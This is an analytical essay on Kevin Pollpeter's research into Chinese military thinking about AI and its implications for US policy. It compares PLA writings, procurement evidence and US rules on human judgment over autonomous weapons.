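# Kevin Pollpeter on US–China military AI competition and what it means for US policy

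## Pollpeter's work on Chinese military AI and the sources behind it

Kevin Pollpeter is an American analyst of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Trained as a Chinese linguist, he works mainly from what Chinese officers, researchers and officials publish, and asks what it implies for the United States. His main work on military artificial intelligence (AI) is *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a short study he wrote with his colleague Amanda Kerrigan during his years at CNA (Center for Naval Analyses), an American research organization. The study surveys 52 articles from the Chinese press to find out how Chinese writers expect AI to change war, and draws conclusions for the US military.

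Both countries are building AI into weapons, intelligence work and command systems, and each plans partly against what it expects of the other. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government panel, warned that China could pass the United States as the world's AI leader "within the next decade". But American planners have limited evidence, because the PLA keeps most details of its AI programs secret and has no recent combat record to study. Wayne Ulman, then the US national intelligence manager for East Asia, noted on a panel at the Air Force Association's annual conference (*2024 Air, Space & Cyber*, 2024) that China last fought in 1979. Chinese military writing provides some of the missing evidence. It is public and plentiful, and much of it comes from people inside the system, though a writer who describes an autonomous drone swarm may not know whether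 anyone in China can build one. How far US policy can rely on such writing depends a good deal on how Pollpeter and Kerrigan chose their articles and what they took from them.

### From space and missiles to AI

Pollpeter mainly studies space, and AI is a late and fairly small part of his work. *How China Fights* (2021), an episode of the US Army podcast The Convergence with him and Kerrigan as guests, lists his publications, including *China Dream, Space Dream*, on Chinese progress in space technology, *Planning for Innovation*, on China's technology, energy, industrial and defense plans, and a chapter on Chinese writings about cyberwarfare and coercion. In 2010 he also wrote a chapter on how the PLA was trying to connect its sensors, communications and command systems so that several services could operate together. Chinese theorists place this kind of warfare at the stage just before AI,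 so his earlier work led him to the subject.

Before joining CNA, he worked at the RAND Corporation and Defense Group Inc., and on a University of California project about innovation and technology in China. In February 2017, according to CNA's *Kevin Pollpeter*, he spoke at a hearing on China's advanced weapons, on a panel that covered counterspace, unmanned and AI weapons. In *PRC Space and Missile Capabilities*, Pollpeter (2023) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The accompanying biography, USCC's *Dr. Kevin Pollpeter* (2023), lists his focus as China's space program and information warfare and does not mention AI.

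In 2024 he became director of research at the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research body. Its staff read Chinese and work from open sources, much as he had at CNA. On the AFA panel that September, he said CASI was planning reports on Chinese drones and humanoid robotics. His other remarks that day were about space, Taiwan and deterrence. The credits of a June 2025 podcast from the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, still list him as director of research.

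It is less clear whether he holds the post now. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *CASI Quarterly update #1 for 2026* (2026) notes under "Personnel" that things were "up in the air". The institute's online staff page did not list him in June 2026, but it listed little beyond a director and a deputy, so his absence doesn't show whether he had left.

Pollpeter's public judgments on military AI date mainly from 2021 to 2023. His institute, the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), has continued to publish on related subjects. *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming*, for example, covers drone swarms and the pairing of crewed with uncrewed systems. But the institute's reports do not necessarily reflect his own opinion, and he has not published a comparable study of the AI developments of the last few years.

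### Three stages of warfare, and Xi's call in 2017

PLA theorists divide modern war into stages according to what decides it. For much of the twentieth century war was mechanized. Machines replaced human strength, and armies competed on the range and speed of their tanks, ships and aircraft and the destructive power of their ammunition. In the 1990s war began to shift toward informatized warfare, in which networks link those platforms into one system and the side that can collect information, and deny it to the enemy, has the advantage. The third stage is intelligent warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*, also translated "intelligentized warfare"), in which AI and autonomous systems are the deciding factors. Pollpeter and Kerrigan distinguish this stage from the second by AI's ability to take over some of the jobs that information systems help people do.

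In an air-defense battery, for example, a mechanized army wants a missile with a longer range. An informatized army wants the battery to receive radar pictures from ships and aircraft many miles away. An intelligent army wants software that sorts the incoming targets and perhaps decides which to shoot at.

The stages overlap in practice. China's Ministry of National Defense said in November 2020 that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and had made significant progress in informatization. PLA writers were already writing about the third stage, although the ministry had not yet described the second as complete.

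On October 18, 2017, China's leader, Xi Jinping, endorsed the third stage in his report to the 19th Congress of the Chinese Communist Party, calling on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Party congresses meet every five years, and officials and researchers treat the reports as a guide to what to work on. Pollpeter and Kerrigan began their sample on that day to see what the discussion looked like after Xi's endorsement.

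Xi's phrase, military intelligentization (*junshi zhinenghua*), is broader than "intelligent warfare". It means applying AI to any military purpose, including software for scheduling aircraft maintenance. Intelligent warfare usually refers to the fighting itself, meaning particular kinds of combat operation and the character of the future battlefield. Chinese writers don't follow this distinction strictly. They often use the two terms side by side and sometimes give intelligent warfare the wider sense, and most of the articles in the sample define neither. The distinction still matters for interpreting Xi, because an order to speed up military intelligentization is an order to use more AI and does not by itself commit the PLA to a battlefield run by machines.

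### The 52 articles

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for both terms in Chinese media between October 18, 2017 and December 1, 2020, and ended up with 52 articles from six outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the PLA. *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, supplied 69 percent of them, or about 36. *Study Times* supplied 9 percent, *China Social Science News* 8 percent, *China National Defense News* 6 percent, and *Science & Technology Daily* and *China Youth Daily* 4 percent each. A department of the Central Military Commission, which heads the PLA, publishes *China National Defense News*, so PLA publishers account for 75 percent of the sample. More than a quarter of the articles had authors from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest-level institute for military science research.

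The two authors then coded the articles by recording which themes each one discussed. Teams of humans and machines came up in 34 of the 52 articles, at least one of data, algorithms and computing power in 31, and ethical questions in 11. These counts measure how much attention each theme got, not how many writers took a given side.

Many of the more consequential points are attributed only to "some writers" or "several writers", so a reader has to check the footnotes for the number. The passage on whether AI makes it easier to strike first cites four articles. Four out of 52 is enough to show that the idea is in circulation, but not to support a statement about what the PLA as a whole believes.

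The 52 articles are not all independent of one another. One author, Chen Dongheng, wrote or co-wrote at least four of the pieces that Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite. Several others belong to a single series on military data that researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences published weekly in *PLA Daily* from September to November 2019. Data may therefore be prominent in the results partly because of one decision to commission a series.

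The notes have smaller problems. On cognitive warfare (operations meant to change what an enemy perceives, believes or is willing to do), Pollpeter and Kerrigan rely partly on journal articles from 2014 and early 2017 and on a *PLA Daily* piece from October 17, 2017, the day before Xi spoke. These are good sources on Chinese thinking, but they fall outside the sample's dates and cannot show how the discussion went after Xi's call.

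One citation is wrong. The footnote for an article that appears to favor human control of autonomous weapons at every step of a fight cites a 1998 book chapter by Wang Gungwu about Chinese people overseas. The authors presumably meant another Wang, but the error means readers can't check the strictest position on human control that they report.

### What the articles can and cannot show

Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge the main limits of their work, starting with the subtitle, "A Preliminary Analysis". They write that the ideas in the articles may not represent official policy, but may show which issues the wider Chinese military community is considering. That seems right, because editors who answer to the PLA choose what *PLA Daily* publishes. An essay there is decent evidence that the PLA allows its people to make that argument in public. When two such essays disagree about whether machines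 will one day replace commanders, it is reasonable to conclude that the PLA has no public line on the question.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that the PLA has not yet reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare. This is probably the best reading of the evidence they had, but classified doctrine could be more settled than the newspapers are, and a survey of newspapers would not show it.

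The articles are much weaker evidence about technology. These outlets are not research journals, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that technical questions get "short shrift" in them and that the opinions may not match what is technically possible. They add that their report "may not reflect actual AI technologies the PLA is developing and/or deploying".

One article in the sample shows why they needed to say so. In a November 2019 article about political work in the PLA, Lu Shaode wrote that the US military had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to force a large number of Iraqi insurgents to surrender. He added that Russia was said to have developed a "zombie gun" that can control people's thoughts and behavior. His evidence was unnamed media reports. Pollpeter and Kerrigan attribute the claims to Lu and note the missing sources, without further comment.

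The story is worthless as information about American or Russian arsenals. Lu and his editors either believed that rival powers had working mind-control weapons or did not mind printing the claim. If a Chinese writer can be this wrong about weapons he thinks already exist, his colleagues' confident accounts of future Chinese swarms deserve little weight as forecasts of what the PLA will have.

Some of the study's conclusions depend more heavily on the articles than others do. Pollpeter and Kerrigan predict that the PLA will adopt AI and autonomous systems even while it argues about how to use them. They cite the military benefits, direction from the top leadership, and the general trend of military technology, which would still support the prediction if half the articles in the sample were wrong. The study's suggestions about how the PLA might fight with AI lack this independent support, so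 they are only as reliable as the articles.

The sample is also old for this field. It ends two years before the release of ChatGPT, so none of its writers were considering today's language models. Writing of this kind has continued. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February on a Chinese text about air warfare that CASI had translated. Its author is Chai Shan, a name that also appears on a 2019 *PLA Daily* article in the sample. The text presents "intelligentized aerial combat" as the inevitable future of air war, and CASI described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". Pollpeter and Kerrigan made no such claim for the articles they read, so at least on air warfare the idea may have moved closer to official doctrine since 2020.

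### A newsletter that follows events

Pollpeter also worked on CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, a biweekly newsletter on civilian and military AI and autonomous systems in China that began on November 2, 2021. Its first issue included a notice of the study. The newsletter collects reports, mostly from Chinese and Western media, of events such as new regulations, product displays, tests and company news. It is therefore more useful than the study, which collects opinions about future war, for dating a development or identifying the firm behind it.

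The newsletter's items are still only as reliable as the reports they draw on. The first issue led with the Zhuhai Airshow, where a state-owned aerospace company displayed a drone, the FH-97, and advertised it as capable of full autonomy. That claim came from the seller, and two of the other drones on display were mockups. An item about uncrewed vessels at a base near Dalian is better supported, because the US Naval Institute had identified the suspected vessels in commercial satellite images. Elsewhere in the issue, a speaker at a Chinese AI congress puts China's entire AI market in 2020 at about 161 billion yuan, while AI revenue for Zhejiang province alone is listed in a provincial report as about 269 billion. The newsletter's writers printed both figures and noted the contradiction.

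## What Chinese military writers expect from AI, and how US concepts differ

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no consensus among PLA researchers on how to define intelligent warfare. One of the few definitions, from a November 2019 article in *China National Defense News*, is the wide use of AI across military work to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". But the researchers share a rough picture in which AI plays a significant role in every military activity, from command and weapons to training and logistics.

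They also largely agree on what the PLA must build first. Most of the articles discuss at least one of data, algorithms and computing power, which are of little use without each other. For instance, a program that recognizes warships in satellite pictures needs many labeled pictures to learn from, an algorithm that finds the right patterns in them, and a computer fast enough to identify a ship before it moves away.

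The advice on data is the most practical. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences urged the PLA to centralize its databases and adopt common formats and open standards, probably because its units were not sharing clean data in 2019. The writing on algorithms and computing is more speculative. Some writers expect war to become a contest between algorithms, in which the side with the better ones predicts battlefield events sooner. Others look to quantum, optical and biological computers for the necessary power, although the large advances in AI since then have run on conventional chips.

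### Who gives the orders

Most of the articles discuss human-machine teams, and most of the writers expect people to keep the leading role, for three reasons. People will still have to invent, design, produce and manage the machines. War is a conflict between people, so winning means influencing people. And machines cannot match human ingenuity, creativity and flexibility, which make commanders better at the "art" of war even if computers are better at the "science".

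Some of these writers refer directly to their Marxist and Maoist training. Mao Zedong taught that people, not weapons, decide wars, and the phrase "decisive factor" recurs in the articles. One writer adds that the PLA's forces often beat stronger enemies through flexible strategy and tactics, and that intelligent machines cannot imitate this.

People must design and build a weapon, but that does not mean they must control it during a fight. The argument about ingenuity is stronger, but it depends on what machines can do at a given time. The whole position is also somewhat less credible because writers in Party and army newspapers have good reason to call people decisive, whatever they expect of the software.

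A minority of the writers think that speed and complexity will push people out of decision-making. They start from the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that each side in a fight repeats. They argue that if AI cuts decision time from seconds to milliseconds, a commander who stops to approve each step will fall behind an enemy who doesn't. One writer expects the present roles to reverse, with people supporting the decisions of machines. He points to the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a Google program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Other writers in the sample point out that Go is a poor model of war because commanders have to act on incomplete and contradictory information.

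The two camps overlap, so "majority" and "minority" describe arguments better than groups of people. In their notes, Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite six articles for the view that machines will displace human commanders. They cite five of the same six for points on the other side, such as the claim that machines cannot replace human creativity. Chai Shan's 2019 article in *PLA Daily*, for example, is cited for both. These writers may believe that people are decisive now and machines will be later, or they may be repeating the orthodox line before speculating.

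A common compromise between these positions divides control by level of command. People make the plans and decide when to start and stop fighting, but leave much more to the machines at the tactical level. In one version, by Dong Wei and Gao Kai, people deploy the forces, handle targeting, assign missions and define success. The weapons then conduct reconnaissance, strike targets and assess the damage on their own. Other writers would limit people to supplying the software and data and setting the goals.

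Not everyone accepts this much delegation. One writer wants commanders at all levels to make decisions personally and issue combat orders, and warns that total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". The writers broadly agree about who should start a war, but disagree about whether an officer must approve a particular strike.

### Swarms and a wider battlefield

The writers all agree that AI will reduce the need for people on the battlefield. The unmanned operation they discuss most is the swarm, a large number of cheap drones that coordinate among themselves. Swarms could scout, jam, deceive and attack from several directions. One writer imagines thousands of drones attacking an expensive air-defense system at once, so that the defender runs out of interceptors or spends far more on each one than the attacker spends on each drone. In another version, a larger "mothership"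 carries the swarm to the fight and commands it.

American planners now reason about cost much as Chinese military writers do. The mission of a new US headquarters for drones and robots is to supply "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange" (quoted in Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Some Chinese writers argue instead that AI will make each unit so effective that a military will need fewer of them, working in small groups across several domains. This could fit with using large numbers of drones, if small human units direct many machines. But the two ideas would lead to different purchases, because a force that expects to lose thousands of drones needs factories that can replace them.

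About a fifth of the articles discuss where future wars will be fought. Writers expect fighting to spread to outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions, because machines can wait in places where people can barely operate. One article names the US X-37B spaceplane and two American hypersonic test vehicles as systems that could give the United States the initiative across domains.

### Attacks on minds and on machines

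Several writers call cognitive warfare an important part of intelligent warfare, and some call it the most important part. They reason that war remains a contest between people. If victory means changing what the enemy's leaders and soldiers are willing to do, influencing their perceptions directly may take fewer resources than destroying their equipment, and might even win without a battle.

Much of what they have in mind is familiar, such as fabricated recordings and online propaganda. But they also include attacks on data, algorithms and command software, which Americans would normally call cyber or electronic warfare. These attacks can affect a commander's decisions because he relies on software to turn sensor data into a picture of the battlefield. An attacker who falsifies the data can make him react late or misjudge the situation without sending him a message.

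One writer extends the idea of cognitive warfare to machines. During a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six of the 13 drones. He describes this as a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", although the "mind" was the drones' control system and nobody's beliefs had to change. American readers therefore can't assume that "cognitive warfare" in a Chinese text means propaganda.

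Pollpeter and Kerrigan draw one inference from each sense of the term. They suggest that the PLA may increase its use of propaganda and disinformation, and they expect it to concentrate on denying and degrading the data, programs and computers behind an enemy's AI. The second inference is better supported, because those targets have military value even if the theory about minds is wrong. They also thought that the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber, electronic and psychological operations, might gain a larger role, but China dissolved it in April 2024.

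### Political will in a war of machines

The PLA has long described political indoctrination and the will to fight as advantages over its likely enemies. Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that AI could weaken both advantages. If machines do most of the fighting, a soldier's readiness to die for the Party matters less, and the PLA may depend more on people who can improve autonomous weapons and use them creatively.

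This inference is sensible, but it holds only if machines replace soldiers instead of fighting beside them. Holding a city would still take soldiers willing to be shot at. Chinese writers have not given up the older idea, and one still lists "indestructible political beliefs" among the qualities that let a weaker force win.

Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the Party will require AI systems to be politically reliable, perhaps by filtering their training data or outputs, and that senior leaders could use AI to monitor operations in detail. Some of the Party's political control would then apply to software rather than soldiers. Mayer gives no example of a PLA system built this way, so this remains conjecture.

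### Whether the PLA has settled its ideas

Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare, which it would apparently need before it could write doctrine. This conflicts with Mayer's main argument that *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a book from China's National Defense University, "codifies" AI, autonomy and cognitive operations as central to Chinese strategy. The book dates from the last year of Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample, but they do not discuss it. If Mayer is right, the PLA had settled its view while writers in its newspapers were still arguing, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan missed that.

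His evidence is thin, however. The commentary is only a few pages long and cites the book as a whole, without the quotations or page numbers a reader would need to check the claim. The book also comes from a military university, so it may shape how officers think, but it is not an order to the force. Even if the book makes AI central to strategy, it may not specify how much freedom to give a swarm. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had already found broad agreement that AI will be central, but no settled view of how to fight with it.

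The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is more useful here. It draws on public statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles from 16 academic journals and newspapers. It covers about twice as many articles as the 2021 study and, because it includes journals, relies less on newspaper essays.

They conclude that the PLA intends to use AI to improve its kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. It plans to integrate AI across the chain, combine information from different domains, get several AI agents to work together, and improve data transmission. Official PLA media also often discuss logistics. They add that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize that integration will be difficult and could create new vulnerabilities.

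These four aims are more specific than most of what Pollpeter and Kerrigan reported, which suggests that the PLA has become surer of what it wants to build since 2020. The 2021 finding therefore looks dated as a description of Chinese priorities. But engineers can pursue all four aims without anyone deciding whether a machine may one day have authority over a commander, so these priorities give little reason to drop the finding on human control. Mayer's argument also gives little reason to drop it.

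### Human judgment in US weapons policy

Pollpeter and Kerrigan do not systematically compare Chinese and American concepts. Readers can still compare their findings with US documents, but only imperfectly, because newspaper essays, which express opinions, don't bind anyone the way a Pentagon directive binds the people who build and use weapons.

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but senior officials must approve some designs before development and again before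 fielding.

"Appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. A US commander who sends a weapon into a defined area to find and destroy enemy radars has exercised judgment at launch, even if nobody approves the individual targets. The Chinese compromise, in which people set the mission and machines complete it, could describe the same arrangement. The clearer difference is procedural, since Pollpeter and Kerrigan report no system of approvals in the Chinese articles comparable to the US one.

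In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 version remains the safest basis for comparison.

Trump's memorandum stresses the chain of command and "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A swarm that an officer supervises and can call back would meet that definition even if the officer didn't choose its targets. If the new directive follows this wording closely, US policy could move toward the Chinese compromise.

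The memorandum also accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Chinese articles give this claim little support, since most of the writers want people to keep some control. But the articles cannot refute it either, because opinions in a newspaper do not show what the PLA does with its weapons. American practice can also differ from written rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's report in which officials said that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the guidelines.

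Americans also disagree about how far the limits should go. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

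Another dispute concerns what counts as a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande note that the directive's test is whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People usually apply the test to the drone or missile, but Bondar and Mande want it to cover the software that assigns targets to a whole force. The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defense bill would similarly extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Chinese writers who expect AI to coordinate operations and control the pace of battle are describing this kind of software.

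Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that different groups in the United States use competing definitions of even a basic term like "autonomous weapons". Despite this disagreement, the Pentagon has had a formal policy for 14 years and is buying drones in quantity. A lack of consensus in *PLA Daily* is therefore weak evidence that the PLA will be slow to field autonomous weapons.

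### Faster decisions across the services

The US counterpart to Chinese hopes for a faster OODA loop is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control to include allies. It is meant to connect sensors and weapons from every service so that, for instance, a ship can fire at a target found by an aircraft. In Chinese terms, this networking belongs mostly to informatized warfare. AI is used when software sorts the data and proposes or chooses the strike. That use is close to the kill-chain work that Wang and colleagues describe in China, and here the two militaries seem to want nearly the same thing.

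The Academy of Military Sciences' call for common data formats addresses a problem the US military shares. Bondar and Mande report that the US services are still building separate systems. In March 2026 the Pentagon effectively made the Maven Smart System, originally built for intelligence and targeting, the core of the joint effort, but the Navy, Air Force and Army continue to pursue their own programs on top of it or alongside it.

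Mayer sees a difference between Western armies and the PLA in who gets to use AI's speed. Western armies practice mission command, in which a senior officer states the aim and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The PLA is more hierarchical, and Mayer argues that its strategists want AI to speed up decisions at the top. This may be right, but many Chinese writers would give machines wide freedom at the tactical level. The two views are consistent only if the PLA is more willing to trust a swarm than a junior officer. The contrast is also weaker on the US side, where Bondar and Mande criticize the American effort for starting with grand concepts at the top and taking years to reach the soldiers who need the software.

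### Where US policy puts attacks on data

US and Chinese concepts of cognitive operations differ mainly in classification. Trump's memorandum does not mention cognitive warfare and treats tampering with data or models as "AI security", alongside technical protection and testing. A Chinese writer could describe the same attack, such as feeding false data to a targeting program, as an operation against the enemy commander's mind.

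The memorandum is about adopting AI, so its omission of influence operations does not show that the United States neglects them. US forces also conduct psychological operations and military deception. But the Chinese classification groups the technical attack with its intended effect on the commander. If a commander has already made a decision based on corrupted data in a targeting system, a US security team that finds and repairs the data may have dealt with only part of the attack.

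## What China can field, and the lessons for US defense planning

Pollpeter relied on counts of missiles and satellites when he testified in April 2023 at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*. His written statement covers space and missiles and does not discuss AI, but it gives an example of what he accepts as evidence of a military capability when good evidence exists.

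### Missiles and satellites

Much of Pollpeter's case depends on missile range. The most common American antiship missile, the Harpoon, reaches about 130 kilometers. China's DF-21D, an antiship ballistic missile, reaches 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers, and the DF-26 reaches more than 3,000, far enough to hit Guam. He lists more than 200 Chinese launchers for short-range ballistic missiles and about 350 for medium- and intermediate-range ones. He also counts more than 500 operating Chinese satellites, including over 200 for remote sensing (collecting images, radar returns or radio signals).

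These figures are less exact than they look. Pollpeter gives the YJ-62 antiship missile a range of 277 kilometers in his text and 400 in a table. He also reported in 2023 that the PLA was "expected to deploy" an antisatellite laser weapon by 2020, and did not say whether it had. But other analysts can correct such mistakes, because they can photograph a launcher or track a satellite.

Pollpeter also used Chinese writing, but mainly to interpret things China had already done. In January 2022, a Chinese satellite towed a dead navigation satellite away from working ones. A country that can do this could also approach and attack an enemy's satellite. Pollpeter cited an assessment that there was no proof China was developing the technique for attacks. He still judged it militarily relevant, partly because Chinese writers stress the value of striking American space systems. When he and Kerrigan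 studied AI, they had Chinese writing but no comparable event.

Pollpeter credits China's success in space and missiles to long-term planning, management changes and foreign technology. The plans set goals 10 to 15 years ahead, and the plan for 2006 to 2020 included 16 large projects, four of them in space. The space program gave one person authority over each project, hired younger engineers and introduced quality checks. Foreign technology was critical. China and Russia cooperated on more than 100 space projects between 2001 and 2016, and US export-violation cases involving China often concern radiation-resistant chips.

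This explanation may not fit AI. Christian Curriden, a RAND analyst who testified the same day, said the PLA had directed missile development from the top for decades. Private companies developed much of the drone technology, and the PLA then wanted it. Military AI probably resembles drones more than missiles, because so much of China's AI expertise is in commercial firms.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

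A missile with better target-recognition software looks the same from the outside as one without it. Gregory Allen, who directed an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the same hearing that Americans "know less, especially at the unclassified level" about China's military uses of AI. CNA's newsletter could report that a company had shown a drone at an airshow, but not whether soldiers could use it in combat.

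The best newer evidence comes from procurement notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help identify and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves.

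Many of the requests concern finding ships and submarines. PLA offices wanted AI to pick out submarines in sonar data, to predict the underwater temperature layers that affect sonar, and to combine readings from different sensors into one track of a ship. Others wanted software to forecast political unrest from news and social media. One asked for a system to produce fake video and audio, with a library of source material in at least ten languages.

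Most of the budgets were small, and deadlines of three to six months were common. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They conclude that the PLA is experimenting widely and building prototypes, often with companies that have not worked for it before.

A request is better evidence than a newspaper article because the office issuing it expects to pay and has to describe what it needs. But a request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working product, as the CSET researchers acknowledge. The figure of 9,000 also needs care because their definition of "AI-related" includes data collection, virtual reality and some hardware. They do not count the requests by purpose. They also do not cite individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so readers cannot check their examples.

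*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, an earlier CSET study (Bresnick 2024), gives reasons to doubt that the PLA will get what it wants quickly. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of those articles' writers thought the United States was ahead in military AI. That is partly a result of the selection, because people who write about obstacles are likely to be more worried than their peers. Bresnick also treated a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that China was weak in it, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. But people also recommend improving technologies that already work.

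The specific complaints are more convincing. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others pointed out that, without a recent war, China had little combat data for training AI, and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of real fighting. Some of these experts' claims about AI itself are out of date, such as the claim that it cannot reason beyond mathematical calculation, but better models do not remove the shortage of combat data.

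American experts have had the opposite worry. Allen told the commissioners in 2023 that the US national security establishment was plainly lagging in its adoption of AI. Experts in each country know their own military's delays in detail and see much less of the other's, so their complaints don't reliably show which military is ahead.

### A drone swarm, from article to unit

The idea of using swarms of thousands of drones to exhaust an air defense appeared in *Study Times* in 2018, but this proves only that the idea was in circulation.

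By 2023 or 2024, a PLA office was asking companies for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once, at distances of over 200 miles. That requirement is still far short of a swarm of thousands. Other requests concerned communications within mixed swarms of unmanned systems. These documents show that parts of the PLA wanted such systems enough to write specifications, and they suggest that the offices did not yet have satisfactory ones. They do not show that any company won a contract, because the CSET collection includes statements of intent and requests for price quotations as well as open tenders.

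The next step would be a trial, and its value would depend on the conditions. According to the Chinese experts Bresnick read, drones in a swarm must constantly exchange data with each other, which is harder than maintaining a link between one drone and its operator, and an enemy can jam the links to ground stations. A flight over an empty range without jamming would show that the drones can fly together, but not that they can keep attacking after losing a third of their number and their connection to the ground.

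A fielded unit would be even stronger evidence. Analysts would look for a named formation with its own drones, trained operators, a supply of replacements and a place in regular exercises. Such a unit would show that the PLA could use swarms routinely, which a successful trial by engineers does not. Probasco and colleagues did not trace the request for 80 aircraft to a contract, a trial or a unit, and they left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers, so their study is not enough to settle whether the PLA has a working swarm.

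China's antisatellite missiles are much further along. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007, and by 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence assessed that the PLA had an operational weapon of this type. Pollpeter could cite both facts in his testimony.

### Officers who cannot decide

Even good software needs competent users, and the PLA doubts the competence of some of its officers. The "five incapables" are things that some officers cannot do: judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops, and deal with the unexpected.

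Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that none of the 52 articles they reviewed argued for using AI to make up for failings like these, although a program that combines reports and proposes plans looks like an obvious remedy. Several writers did expect AI to help the PLA catch up with American technology or overtake it.

Probasco and colleagues write in the summary of their 2026 study that the PLA does see decision-support software as a way to compensate for weak officers. Later they write, more cautiously, that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in it for this reason, and they quote no request with that stated purpose. Both findings could be right, since the PLA may have come to this view after 2020, or its planners may have held it while newspaper writers discussed other things.

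Software would probably help with some of the five failings more than others. It can show an officer more clearly where forces are and suggest where to send his own. It would probably help him less in new situations, which Chinese writers name as one of AI's main weaknesses. An officer who cannot judge a situation would also have trouble noticing when the software has misjudged it. If the PLA gives such officers more AI, they may make routine decisions faster but still fail when an enemy surprises them.

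### Preparing for a more effective PLA

The 2021 study contains only a few sentences of planning advice. Pollpeter and Kerrigan want the US military to begin preparing for a PLA that AI and autonomy have made more effective. They say it should also use more AI and autonomy itself and work out how to defend these systems from attack. They recommend dialogue with China as well, but name no weapons to buy and propose no budget.

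Pollpeter's testimony and the CSET requests suggest that a more effective PLA might appear first in targeting at sea. He expected future naval war to depend on the range of weapons and on the systems that find targets and pass on the information. China already has the range, and AI could improve the targeting, although Pollpeter did not make this last point.

For example, a warship moving at 30 knots covers about 56 kilometers in an hour. If analysts take an hour to find it in a satellite image, it could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometers. If software finds it in ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 270 square kilometers. A missile that China already owns would then have a much better chance of finding the ship, without the need for a swarm or a new theory of war.

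It would require good sensors and fast communications, and the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study complained about both. They noted that military ships are hard to tell from civilian ones in crowded waters, and some wrote that it was often impossible to send data to processing centers in real time. With such delays, faster image analysis would save little time.

Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception, ways to defeat sensors, and forces that can keep operating under surveillance. These measures fit the evidence well, since so many of the requests concern finding American ships and submarines. They would also help against Chinese targeting that relied on human analysts.

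Pollpeter's recommendations to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission were mostly about quantity. He cited the war in Ukraine and a war game in which the two sides used thousands of guided weapons in the first weeks. If those were a fair guide, he said, the United States should prioritize stockpiling long-range missiles and expanding defense production faster. When a commissioner asked for his most important recommendation, he said to fund and organize export controls properly and to support basic research. He doubted that even a major reform of the controls would stop China's progress in space and missiles.

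That doubt came from the history of the space program. The United States had allowed almost no space cooperation with China since the late 1990s, and Pollpeter concluded that this had probably slowed China without stopping it. He added that controls work differently in each industry, and he did not apply the conclusion to AI. In AI, China depended more heavily on American products than it did in space, at least in 2023. Allen testified that US companies had designed more than 95 percent of the chips used in China's data centers to train large AI models.

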